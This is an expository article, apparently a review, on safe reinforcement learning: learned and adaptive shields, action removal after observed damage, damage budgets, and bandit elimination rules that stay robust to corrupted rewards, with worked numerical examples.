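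| Built from recorded choices | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The threshold shield never intervened, although the drone was over the limit. The two constructed shields kept to the limit and allowed more than twice as many choices as the zero-risk shield. These two need a model with correct transition probabilities, which a learner in a new environment usually doesn't have.

### Learning the model while the shield is running

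*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The algorithm counts transitions as the agent explores, estimates a range for each probability, and periodically computes a new shield. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits it.

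Their default is a robust shield, updated every 1,000 episodes, with a 5% limit on risk over the next 100 steps. If no action meets the limit, the shield permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

At the start, almost every action looks too risky because the algorithm has no data. The shield cannot distinguish an action that has often caused damage from one that the agent has hardly tried. Brorholt and colleagues found that if the agent explores only permitted actions, it eventually stops trying new ones after the shield has found an acceptable route. They therefore let it choose at random from all actions, including forbidden ones, on 5% of steps. The shield offers no protection on those steps, but the random choices led the agent to better routes in two of the five test environments.

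The five environments were an aircraft avoiding another plane, an ant walking around a predator, a field of sinkholes, a choice between two roads, and a spacecraft-like task near a gravity well. Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times and compared the results with those of an unshielded agent and an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities.

In most environments, the learned shield allowed about as many violations during training as the oracle. The two differed mainly in reward. In the gravity task, the final policy under the learned shield earned 8.27, less than half of the 19.86 earned under the oracle, although the two policies were unsafe in similar shares of episodes (3.9% and 4.5%). The unshielded agent earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe.

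Revision removed some of the early caution. After one or two updates, the default shield could usually find actions that met the 5% limit in every environment except the aircraft one. A shrink-only rule starting from the same pessimistic shield could never have restored those actions.

But being able to restore an action doesn't help if the agent never collects the evidence needed to restore it. In the aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and used it often. Its risk estimates for that route became precise while those for better routes stayed uncertain, so the robust shield kept the agent on the mediocre route. The optimistic shield allowed more of the alternatives.

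### What a revision costs the learner

In three of the environments, reward dropped after the first update, at episode 1,000, and recovered as the agent adapted. Brorholt and colleagues write that the agent "effectively experiences a different environment". Its proposals no longer had the same results, although the physical environment had not changed.

Suppose the agent has learned that a corridor is valuable because it leads to a door, and a new shield forbids going through that door. The corridor's old value is now too high. If the learner takes the maximum over permitted actions, each update moves the corridor's table entry towards the new value. With the learning rate of 0.1 used in these experiments, closing 90% of the gap takes 22 updates. Entries further from the door can't settle until the nearer ones do. If the new shield instead permits a door that the old one forbade, the agent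 may have little data about what lies behind it.

Updating less often gives the learner more time to adapt but leaves false exclusions in place for longer. The table shows the final reward for different intervals, with the percentage of unsafe episodes in parentheses.

| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
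| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 1,500 | 6.17 (3.7%) | 54.40 (3.6%) | 11.02 (3.5%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Frequent updates did badly in the antlion and gravity tasks, but well among the sinkholes. A shorter interval also means that the first revision uses less data and may commit the agent to a poor route, so the disruption to learning can't be the only cause of the bad results.

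Brorholt and colleagues use estimates that converge, so the shield should eventually settle, but only if the agent keeps trying every transition, including the dangerous ones. An agent that always obeys the shield may settle on a wrong permission set, while one that keeps exploring outside the shield will keep causing some damage. I think this is a more serious problem than the temporary drop in reward.

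Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually demanding more safety. That would be close to a shrink-only rule, because the permission set would mostly contract over time. The agent could explore widely at first, but more of the damage would come early.

### Limits that tighten and then relax

So far the environment has stayed the same while the estimates improved. If the environment itself changes, a designer may want to restrict the agent only until it has adapted. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* sets the highest acceptable predicted cost of an action to

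τ = τ₀ − λ max(0, ρ − 1)

Here τ₀ is the normal limit and λ controls how strongly it tightens. The ratio ρ divides the forecast change in the environment by the largest change the agent has reliably recovered from. With τ₀ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, a ratio of 2 lowers the limit to 0.2. An action with a predicted cost of 0.25 is then forbidden, but is allowed again once ρ falls to 1.5. The limit never rises above τ₀, so the designer can decide in advance how permissive the system may become.

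If the learner could observe ρ and the rules for computing it stayed fixed, this would amount to a fixed shield with more states. If ρ is hidden, the learner sees an action succeed at one moment and the shield replace the same action at the next.

The method was tested on a simulated motorway merge with changing traffic, in ten runs of 20,000 steps. In the first 1,000 steps after a change, the average violation rate was 6.9% without the method and 5.1% with the shield alone. Adding a reward penalty based on the same forecast reduced it to 4.4%. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, the rate was 7.0% without the method, 3.1% with the shield alone and 4.0% with both the shield and the penalty.

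These results suggest that the shield reduces violations, but they provide little evidence about whether relaxing it is a good idea. The traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so a 1,000-step window contained about 500 further changes. There was also no comparison with a limit that stayed tight, and no full analysis of task reward, where the benefit of relaxing should appear.

### Repairing a shield whose assumptions fail

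A change in the environment can also make the original rules impossible to follow. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) studies a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original shield is built on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the shield has no action to permit, because running the pump breaks one rule and leaving it off breaks the other.

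Their system monitors the assumptions and repairs the specification when one fails. It first weakens the failed assumption. If no strategy can then meet all the requirements, it weakens a requirement too. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane. A learner with this adaptive shield met the repaired requirements in every test, while one with a fixed shield that enforced both original rules never did. The two learners' average rewards were similar, at −765 and −747.

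A shrink-only rule could not have made this repair, because the repair adds permission to leave the pump off when the water is high. Such a rule could have handled part of the second test, a submarine game in which oxygen starts to run out faster than the model predicts, because keeping the submarine safe there means forbidding some dives that used to be acceptable. The system also dropped the goal of reaching some divers, because the submarine could no longer get to them without running out of oxygen.

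The mine repair weakens the protection against flooding. It guarantees that the water will eventually be cleared only if the methane repeatedly disappears for long enough to pump. This is probably the right choice when the alternative is an explosion, but the program makes the choice automatically. A designer might want to approve any repair that relaxes a safety requirement before it takes effect.

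## Removing actions after observed damage

Most of the shields described so far need some model of the environment, even if it only lists the possible transitions. A learner with no model can discover that an action is unsafe only by trying it. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano and colleagues study such learners under a shrink-only rule. After each action, the learner receives a damage signal, 1 if something unsafe happened and 0 otherwise, and uses these signals to decide which actions to remove. It will cause some damage during training, and the question is how much it must cause before it has removed every unsafe action.

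### One strike

The simplest case has a single state, so no action affects what the learner can do next. Suppose a robot has 20 ways to grip a glass, and grip *a* breaks the glass with a fixed but unknown probability μₐ. If the designer wants no breakages, any grip with μₐ above zero is unsafe. The Flawless Inspector starts with all 20 grips permitted and removes a grip the first time it breaks a glass.

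Castellano and colleagues measure exposure, the number of times the learner tries an unsafe option, whether or not it causes damage that time. An option with damage rate μₐ takes 1/μₐ tries on average to cause damage, so the expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/μₐ over the unsafe options. If three of the grips are unsafe, with damage rates of 50%, 10% and 1%, the sum is 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 tries. Most of these tries come from the grip with the 1% damage rate. The robot breaks at most three glasses, one for each unsafe grip.

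This bound holds however the robot chooses among the remaining grips. But if it stops trying an unsafe grip, it will never remove it. To guarantee that the learner finds every unsafe option, Castellano and colleagues require it to choose each of the n remaining options with probability at least λ/n, for some fixed λ between 0 and 1. With K options, M of them unsafe and each of those with a damage rate of at least μ_low, the expected number of tries until the last removal is at most

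(1 / (λ μ_low)) × [K/M + (K − 1)/(M − 1) + … + (K − M + 1)/1]

For the 20 grips, with uniform choice (λ = 1) and μ_low = 1%, this is about 3,400 tries. The paper then replaces the sum with a shorter logarithmic formula, but that step uses an inequality in the wrong direction, and the formula gives only about 2,700.

A learner that removes actions after observed damage has finite exposure to them, because it only needs to know that an action has caused damage, not how bad the action is. A learner looking for the best option can't stop trying an action so early. It has to keep returning to options that look inferior in case it has misjudged them, and the number of these tries grows without limit.

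### Waiting for more evidence

Often the designer can accept a little damage. Suppose a grip is acceptable if it breaks at most 10% of glasses. One breakage now proves very little, so the Relaxed Inspector keeps a score for each option and removes the option only when the score gets high enough. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

Λ = log [ probability of the record if the damage rate is μ / probability of the record if it is μ − ε ]

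Here μ is the limit and ε is a slack that the designer chooses. The learner removes the option once Λ reaches log(1/α), where α is the tolerance for removing a safe option. This is a one-sided version of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. The learner can use it to classify an option as unsafe but never as safe, so every remaining option stays subject to removal indefinitely.

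With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, each breakage raises the score by log 2, or 0.693, and each unbroken glass lowers it by 0.054, so one breakage cancels out about 13 successes. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 3.00, so a new grip that breaks five glasses in a row is removed.

The threshold limits wrongful removals because any record that leads to removal is at least 1/α times as probable at a damage rate of μ as at μ − ε. The probabilities of all such records add up to at most 1 at rate μ, so they add up to at most α at rate μ − ε. An option with a damage rate of μ − ε therefore has at most probability α of ever being removed, however many times the learner tests it. Options with lower damage rates are even less likely to be removed.

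Castellano and colleagues define the conservation ratio as the share of safe options still permitted. The ratio is always 1 for the Flawless Inspector. For the Relaxed Inspector, its expected value is at least 1 − α, but the ratio then includes only options with damage rates of μ − ε or less.

The time to remove an unsafe option depends on how fast its score rises. For an option exactly at the limit, the average rise per try is

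kl(μ, μ − ε) = μ log(μ / (μ − ε)) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ) / (1 − μ + ε))

which is 0.0207 in the example. The paper's bound on the expected number of tries is 1 + log(1/α) / kl(μ, μ − ε). This gives about 146 tries at α = 0.05 and 224 at α = 0.01. The proof treats the last try as an average one, although the last try always causes damage, because only damage raises the score. Allowing for that gives 179 and 257.

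Reducing the slack increases the number of tries needed more than reducing the tolerance does. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the paper's bound rises from 146 tries to about 1,180, because the learner has to distinguish a damage rate of 10% from one of 8%.

The same calculation works for other damage rates. The table uses μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05.

| True damage rate | Average change in score per try | Result |
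|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.047 | Removed with probability below 5% |
| 5% | −0.017 | Removed with probability at most 5% |
| 8% | +0.006 | Removed after 525 to 646 tries on average |
| 10% | +0.021 | Removed after 145 to 179 tries on average |
| 20% | +0.095 | Removed after 31 to 39 tries on average |
| 50% | +0.320 | Removed after 9 to 12 tries on average |

The grip in the 8% row meets the designer's 10% limit on broken glasses, but the test is certain to remove it eventually if the learner keeps trying it. Castellano and colleagues describe the test as inconclusive for options between μ − ε and μ, but with repeated trials the result depends only on whether an option's score tends to rise. In this example the score tends to rise for any damage rate above about 7.2%, so that is the limit the designer has set in practice.

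A long record without damage also delays removal. A grip that has handled 1,000 glasses without a breakage has a score of −54. If it then wears out and starts to break half the glasses, the robot removes it only after about 180 more tries, compared with about 10 for a new grip that breaks glasses at the same rate. The theory assumes that damage rates never change, so it doesn't cover this case.

*Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a learner that also has to find the best option. In its drug discovery example, chemists can test a compound's potency and toxicity in separate experiments. The learner eliminates a compound either because it is too toxic or because a compound already shown to be safe is more potent, whichever is easier to establish. The number of tests grows with the inverse square of the gap between the compound's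 toxicity and the limit, or between the two compounds' potencies. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, if a compound's toxicity is 0.52 and the limit is 0.5, confirming that it is too toxic takes about 1/0.02² = 2,500 tests. If its potency is 0.3 below that of the safe compound, about 11 tests might be enough to eliminate it.

Their two-sided test can certify a compound as safe or conclude that no safe compound exists, while the Relaxed Inspector can do neither. But the Relaxed Inspector doesn't need to remove a safe option just because another is better, which is useful if the designer might later change the robot's reward.

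### A thousand options

Castellano and colleagues tested the Relaxed Inspector on 1,000 options with damage rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 20%. The limit was 10%, so about half the options were unsafe. They varied the tolerance and the slack, and averaged 16 runs for each setting. As the theory predicts, raising either one reduced the exposure but caused more safe options to be removed.

*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), an earlier version of the work, followed the same kind of experiment over time. Exposure and the conservation ratio both levelled off, as they should once the permission set stops changing. With a tolerance of 10% and a slack of 0.05, the learner removed most unsafe options in fewer tries than the bound of about 112, though a few took longer. The average number of tries was below the bound because many of the unsafe options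 had damage rates well above the limit.

The conservation ratio makes these results look better than they are because, with a slack of 0.05, it includes only the 250 or so options with damage rates below 5%. Another 250 have rates between 5% and 10%, and about 138 of those are above 7.2%, where scores begin to rise. If the learner runs long enough, it will lose all 138, even though each one meets the limit, and the ratio will not fall.

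### Damage that arrives later

In a Markov decision process, an action can be unsafe because of the state it leads to. For example, a robot may be able to step from a landing onto an icy ramp. Every action at the top of the ramp takes the robot to the bottom, where every action makes it fall off the edge.

The barrier learner, which Castellano and colleagues introduced in *Assured RL*, handles this with a second table, B(s, a). Every entry starts at 0, meaning that the action is permitted. After each step, the learner makes the update

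B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, b)

where d is the damage signal, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. If d is 0, then log(1 − d) is 0. If d is 1, it is minus infinity. So an entry becomes minus infinity if the action causes damage, or if it leads to a state where every entry is already minus infinity. Nothing finite can cancel minus infinity, so the entry never changes again.

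On the ramp, the robot first has to try each action at the bottom and fall. When it next tries an action at the top, it receives no damage signal but arrives in a state with no permitted actions, so the learner removes that action too. Once every action at the top is gone, the learner can remove the step from the landing onto the ramp. The other actions on the landing stay permitted.

If every damage signal is correct, the table ends up permitting exactly the actions after which the agent can still avoid damage with certainty. The barrier learner has to cause damage to find these actions. An exact kernel computation under the strict probability-one condition would permit the same ones without causing damage, but it needs a correct model.

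The time this takes depends on the lag L in the bound quoted earlier. For the ramp, L is 2. Castellano and colleagues sort the hopeless states into L layers by how many steps they are from damage, then analyse a slower learner that must finish one layer before starting the next. Finding the unsafe actions within a layer is the same problem as finding the grips that break glasses. The bound contains the factor L + 1 because there is one stage for each layer and one more for unsafe actions in safe states.

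For the ten-location robot, increasing the lag from 3 to 9 raises the bound on the average number of samples needed to finish from about 5,900 to 14,900. Multiplying these figures by 5.6 gives enough samples to be 99% sure of finishing.

Finding a nearly optimal policy usually takes much longer than learning the barrier. Castellano and colleagues cite a known result in which the number of samples grows with |S| |A| / ((1 − γ)³ e²), where e is the acceptable error in the values. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the same robot needs 4 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 1,600 for the barrier at a lag of 3. This advantage depends on damage being reasonably common. If some transitions happen once in a million tries, the barrier needs 160 million samples instead of 1,600.

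### Adding the barrier to Q-learning

A common alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever damage occurs. If the penalty is 100 and an action causes damage 1% of the time, the expected penalty is 1, and a learner will still take the action for an extra reward of 2. Adding B(s, a) to Q(s, a) makes the penalty infinite, so no reward can compensate for it.

The barrier also doesn't depend on the reward. Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy's value splits into a reward part and a safety part, which the agent can learn separately. If the robot gets a new delivery task on the same floor, it can keep its barrier and relearn only the rewards. The barrier also works with other learning algorithms, such as SARSA, which updates its table using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one.

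They tested this on a simulated robot that moves at a constant 0.5 metres per second around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot chooses a heading every half second. Touching the obstacle or a wall counts as damage. They divided the robot's position and heading into 3,528 cells, with eight actions in each, so the barrier table had 28,224 entries. The robot learned the barrier in 2 million episodes from random starting points, choosing at random among the actions it had not yet excluded.

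The agent with the barrier then learned to drive to a target on the other side of the obstacle. A standard Q-learning agent learned the same task without the barrier, with a penalty of 100 for a collision. At several stages of training, Castellano and colleagues ran 100 trajectories in which each agent always took the action with the highest learned value. The agent with the barrier reached the target in all 100. The standard agent reached it in 49, both after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000. When both succeeded, the agent with the barrier was usually faster.

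This result strongly supports having a barrier, but not learning one. Barrier training took 2 million episodes, 40 times as many as the longest training stage reported for the standard agent, and the collisions in those episodes are part of the damage the method causes. A fairer test would have given both agents the same total number of episodes, or the same number of collisions.

The agent with the barrier also kept further from the obstacle, and the grid is a likely reason. Within a cell beside the obstacle, the same heading can be safe from some positions and lead to a collision from others. One collision excludes that heading for the whole cell, and the exclusion can then spread to neighbouring cells, as described for the car at the wall. The robot loses only a little space this way in an open room, but it could lose the only route through a narrow corridor.

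### Replacing the table with a network

A finer grid would reduce the problem but would need a much larger table. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a neural network for systems with continuous states and deterministic transitions. The network labels an action unsafe if the agent is already in a failure state or if the action leads to a state where every action is unsafe.

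Labeling every action in every state "unsafe" also satisfies this rule. A table that starts with everything permitted can't reach that solution without evidence against each entry, but a network can, because adjusting its prediction for one state also changes its predictions for others. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution describes a region where the agent can stay safe forever, although the region may leave out safe states from which the agent could never reach it.

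To prevent the collapse, the method adds examples known to be safe, such as a pendulum standing almost upright. It also recomputes the "unsafe" labels each time the network is retrained, so an action excluded in one round can return in the next. Recomputing the labels gives up the shrink-only rule, and with it the limit on the number of changes, but allows retraining to correct the network's mistakes.

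On a simulated pendulum that had to avoid falling past horizontal, the method failed less often during training than an earlier method that learns a discounted safety score, and it was almost perfectly safe after training. The earlier method was perfectly safe only with its strictest thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to explore.

### How false alarms build up

The guarantee that the Flawless Inspector never removes a safe option assumes that safe options never produce a damage signal, but real sensors produce false alarms. If a sensor wrongly reports damage on 0.1% of tries, the probability that a safe grip remains permitted is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, after 1,000 tries and about 0.007 after 5,000.

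Collecting more data doesn't help the learner recover either, because more tries produce more false alarms. The barrier learner has the same weakness. Q-learning converges only if the agent keeps trying every permitted action in every state, but an agent that does this with an imperfect sensor will eventually remove them all. Its permission set does settle, as the counting argument guarantees, but the agent is left unable to act.

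Requiring two damage signals before removal only delays the loss of safe grips to false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, a safe grip has a 4% chance of remaining permitted after 5,000 tries. The Relaxed Inspector does much better because it counts successes in an option's favour. With the settings in the table above, it has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of ever removing a safe grip because of these false alarms.

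That figure holds only if the false alarms are independent. If a sensor jams for five tries in a row, that is enough to remove a new grip, and deliberately corrupted signals are even harder to handle. Castellano and colleagues also don't extend the test to the barrier learner, where it would be most useful because one false exclusion can cause others.

### Giving the agent a damage budget

Even with a perfect sensor, a rule that allows no risk may leave the agent with no permitted actions. If every move across a wet floor has a one-in-10,000 chance of a fall, every move is unsafe by definition, and the barrier learner will eventually forbid them all. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) works out in full a less strict version, in which the agent may suffer up to a fixed number of damage events per run.

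The agent has to remember how much of the budget is left, because the right action depends on it. Each state-action pair has a minimum budget k(s, a), the smallest budget with which the agent can take that action and be certain of never overspending. The algorithm sets every k(s, a) to 0 and repeatedly applies

k(s, a) ← max over possible next states s′ of [ 1 if damage is possible on the way, otherwise 0, + min k(s′, b) ]

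Suppose a direct route to the charger passes through two narrow doorways, either of which might scrape the robot, while a longer route is clear. The direct route needs a budget of 2 and the longer one needs 0, so a robot with a budget of 2 may take the direct route. If it gets scraped once, it can finish that trip but must take the longer route next time.

The permission set for each location therefore only shrinks during a run, and it resets when the next run starts. If the state includes the remaining budget, the permission sets don't shrink, and the agent faces a fixed problem, as it would with a fixed shield.

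To compute the minimum budgets, the learner needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. For the ten-location robot, if every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.1, 113 samples of each state-action pair are enough to find all the outcomes with 99% probability. Collecting these samples, about 4,500 in total, requires a simulator or some other way to sample any pair at will.

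A damage budget is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on average damage because it holds in every run. In an example from Castellano and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses either to end the run or to take an action that earns one point and causes one unit of damage. With a budget of 5, the best policy takes the damaging action five times and then stops. If the limit is instead an average of 5 units per run, the best policy that ignores past damage takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 at each step. This policy causes more than 5 units of damage in about a third of runs and more than 20 in about 2%.

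But the budget has to cover the worst possible run, however unlikely, so it doesn't solve the problem of the wet floor. A route with 20 doorways, each with a 1% chance of a scrape, needs a budget of 20, although the average damage is 0.2. If the robot must keep crossing the wet floor indefinitely, no finite budget is enough. The method suits tasks where damage is possible at a few known points and the agent can avoid it everywhere else.

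### Budgets in later work

Researchers have since studied budgets in their own right. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* describes several methods that, like this one, include the remaining budget or the accumulated cost in the state. In one of them, McMahan and Zhu (2024) handle cost limits that must hold with certainty at every step. They also prove that some versions of the problem are computationally hard.

 

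*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) itself applies the idea to tasks that never end, and tracks the accumulated violation throughout learning.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) returns to limits on average damage, which can be met even when every action carries some risk. Its method uses recorded data to estimate the lowest expected future damage after each action, giving less weight to later damage, and permits the action only if this estimate is within the remaining damage budget.

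In a random environment, subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose the budget is 1, and an action leads with equal probability to a state with no further cost or to one where the agent can't avoid a cost of 2. The expected cost is 1, so the method permits the action. If the agent reaches the second state, it needs a budget of 2 but has only 1, so no action is permitted. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity in such environments, chosen so that a permitted action always remains. Their method matched or outperformed earlier ones on standard benchmarks and on a ship-navigation task based on traffic in the Singapore Strait.

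A limit on average harm still allows an occasional very harmful action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by converting the total harm still allowed into a limit on the harm from each action. This limit also depends on how many steps remain, so an agent that has caused little harm by late in a run could regain actions that were too harmful to be allowed at the start.

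## Discarding options on early or corrupted evidence

A learner can also remove options because they earn too little, and misleading early results can then lead it to discard the best one. Researchers usually study this as a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among K options, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. As with the robot's grips, there is only one state. Discarding the best option corresponds to a false exclusion.

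### When to discard an option

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a rule called Successive Elimination. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner tries every remaining option equally often. After n tries of each, it draws a confidence interval around each observed average, with radius

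α = √( ln(cKn² / δ) / n )

Here δ is the chance of error the designer accepts, and c is a constant above 4. The learner discards an option once its observed average is at least 2α below the highest one. If every true average lies inside its interval, the best option can't fall that far behind, so the learner keeps it.

The factor K divides the error allowance among the options, as in Zahavy and colleagues' test, and n² divides it over time. By Hoeffding's inequality, an option's average after n tries is off by α or more with probability at most 2δ/(cKn²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, summing this bound over all n shows that the chance of an option's interval ever failing is below δ/K. The chance that any of the K options' intervals ever fails is therefore below δ, so the best option survives with probability at least 1 − δ.

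Without the division over time, an ordinary 95% interval would have a 5% chance of failing at each check, and over an unlimited number of checks the running average would be certain to leave it eventually. The division widens the radius only slightly, because K and n are inside a logarithm. After 1,000 tries of each option, going from two options to 2,000 widens the radius by about 17%.

Even-Dar and colleagues also give a faster method, Median Elimination, which drops the worse-looking half of the options at each stage. It may drop the best option and guarantees only that a nearly optimal one probably remains.

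Elimination can be extended to Q-learning by keeping an upper and a lower estimate of each action's value. The learner ignores an action while its upper estimate is below the highest lower estimate in that state. It repeats this comparison at every visit, so an ignored action can return if the lower estimates of its rivals fall. The set of available actions can therefore grow again, whereas in the bandit version it only shrinks.

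### How a few hundred false zeros remove the best option

The guarantee assumes that the rewards really come from the options. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies what happens when an adversary changes some of those rewards. In click fraud, for example, bots repeatedly trigger a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, to make it look unpopular. Corruption can also be accidental, as when building work next door temporarily spoils a good restaurant.

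Suppose two options each give a reward of 1 or 0, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the learner has 10,000 rounds. Lykouris and colleagues use the radius √(ln(2KT/δ)/n), which divides the error allowance, δ, by the total number of rounds, T. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(800,000) = 13.59.

The learner alternates between the options, and an adversary sets every reward from the better one to zero. The observed averages are then about 0 and 0.5. The learner discards the better option when

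0.5 > 2√(13.59/n), or n > 16 × 13.59 = 217.5

The learner discards the better option after trying each option 218 times, which takes 436 rounds. In those rounds, the adversary changes about 131 of the better option's 218 rewards to zero, since the other 87 would have been zero anyway. The adversary can then stop changing rewards. The learner plays the worse option for the remaining 9,564 rounds and loses 0.1 per round, or about 956 in total.

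If the learner had kept alternating, the better option's average would have overtaken the other's after about 1,090 more tries. The elimination rule prevents those tries, so the damage is permanent.

The figure of 956 overstates the attack's effect, because the learner would also lose ground over 10,000 rounds without an attack. It needs about 5,437 tries of each option to discard the worse one, so it would usually alternate between them to the end and lose about 500. The attack makes a much larger difference over 100,000 rounds, because the learner would otherwise have time to benefit from discarding the worse option. It loses about 640 in an honest run and almost 10,000 under an attack with 255 zeros.

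A narrower radius doesn't solve the problem. Hoeffding's inequality would allow a radius smaller by a factor of √2, which would halve the number of tries needed for a correct elimination but also halve the number of zeros needed for the attack.

### Widening the interval

If the total corruption is at most C, it can shift an average over n tries by at most C/n. Lykouris and colleagues therefore add C/n to the radius, which restores the guarantee that the best option survives with probability at least 1 − δ.

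The table shows the reward lost over 100,000 rounds by choosing the worse option, assuming the uncorrupted rewards match their averages. The attack consists of 255 zeros at the start.

| Radius | Loss without an attack | Loss under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 636 | 9,975 |
| Widened, with C = 255 | 1,480 | 1,704 |

The wider interval more than doubles the loss when nobody attacks. The designer also has to know an upper limit on the corruption C, and the guarantee no longer holds if the actual corruption exceeds that limit.

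Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the elimination rule to reduce the loss on honest data. The fast copy uses ordinary intervals and makes most of the choices. The slow copy chooses with probability 1/C in each round. The adversary can't tell in advance which copy will choose, so on average at most about one unit of corruption reaches the slow copy.

When the slow copy discards an option, the fast copy must discard it too. If the fast copy has already discarded the better option by mistake, it eventually has no options left, and the learner then uses one that the slow copy still permits. The learner can therefore regain an option that the fast copy wrongly removed, even though each copy's list only shrinks.

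Recovery can be very slow. With C = 255, the slow copy makes only about 390 choices in 100,000 rounds, but it needs about 16,500 choices, or more than four million rounds, to distinguish 0.6 from 0.5. Widening the interval is therefore the better repair in this example.

When the total amount of corruption, C, is unknown, the learner can run about log₂ T copies of the elimination rule in parallel over T rounds, using each copy half as often as the one before. The copies used least often receive little of the corrupted data, and their eliminations override those of the copies used more often. This avoids estimating C, but the upper bound on loss with honest data is larger than the ordinary rule's by a factor that grows with log T. Under corruption, the bound grows in proportion to C.

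Lykouris and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. With two options, an algorithm whose loss on uncorrupted data grows only with log T must try the worse one very rarely, so it hardly tries that option for long periods. An adversary who makes the better option look worse before such a period can keep the algorithm from choosing the better option for a long time. For some corruption levels C, the resulting loss is proportional to C with constant probability. The proof also applies to algorithms that never ban an option, so dropping the formal ban is not enough to remove the weakness.

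### Choosing at random

Sometimes the learner only has to name the best option at the end. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking*, give the example of a company that has ten vaccine designs and can afford 1,000 tests, some of which may involve unsuitable subjects.

A standard method, Successive Halving, divides the rounds into phases and drops the worse half of the options after each phase. It follows a fixed schedule, so an adversary who knows the method also knows which option comes next. Zhong and colleagues prove that lowering the best option's rewards during the first phase alone can make the method fail at least half the time.

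Suppose a learner has 16,000 rounds and 32 options, one with an average of 0.6 and the others with 0.5. It divides the rounds into five phases of 3,200, so it tries each option 100 times in the first phase. The adversary changes about 20 of the best option's successes to failures, which lowers its average to about 0.4. The best option then misses the top half about 98% of the time, and when it does, the learner discards it permanently.

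Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking also keeps a shrinking list, but picks from it at random in every round, so the adversary must decide what to corrupt without knowing which option the learner will try. To lower the best option's expected average to 0.4, the adversary has to corrupt it throughout the phase, which takes 0.2 × 3,200 = 640 units of corruption instead of 20. Spreading 20 units over the phase would lower the average by only about 0.006.

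The method also uses only the current phase's data when it drops options, so corruption in one phase doesn't affect later estimates of the options that survive. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with C units of corruption and L options, the final choice is probably within 8C⌈log_u L⌉/T of the best. The designer chooses u, and the method keeps about one option in u after each phase. A larger u means fewer phases and a tighter limit on the gap between the final choice and the best option, but a weaker guarantee on the probability of failure.

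When the data are uncorrupted, this robust method has a weaker guarantee than Successive Halving, because the exponent in its bound on the failure probability can be up to 48 times smaller. In the example with 32 options, the bound falls below 5% only after about 29 million rounds. The method probably does much better in practice than the bound suggests. In simulations of an attack with 32 options and 2,000 rounds, it identified the best option more often than Successive Halving did.

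No method can cope with unlimited corruption. If the best option leads the second by Δ, an adversary capable of corruption of slightly more than 2Δ per round can make options with values of 0.6 and 0.5 look like 0.4 and 0.5. The learner then sees the same data as in an uncorrupted problem where the second option is best. Zhong and colleagues prove that every algorithm therefore has some problem on which it fails with probability close to one half or more. With 32 options and u = 2, their guarantee covers corruption up to Δ/40 per round, 1/80 of this limit.

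*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) instead assumes that each observation has a fixed probability of being corrupted, and that corrupted values can be arbitrarily large. The method compares options by their medians, which a few extreme values barely affect. In a salary survey with answers between zero and $1 million, corrupting 10% of them could move the average by about $100,000, but would usually move the median much less.

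Some error remains however much data the learner collects, so it can't reliably separate options whose medians are too close. Medians also wouldn't help in the attack above. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the median gives little information about the average, and the model of occasional corruption doesn't cover 218 false zeros in a row.

### Bad luck without an adversary

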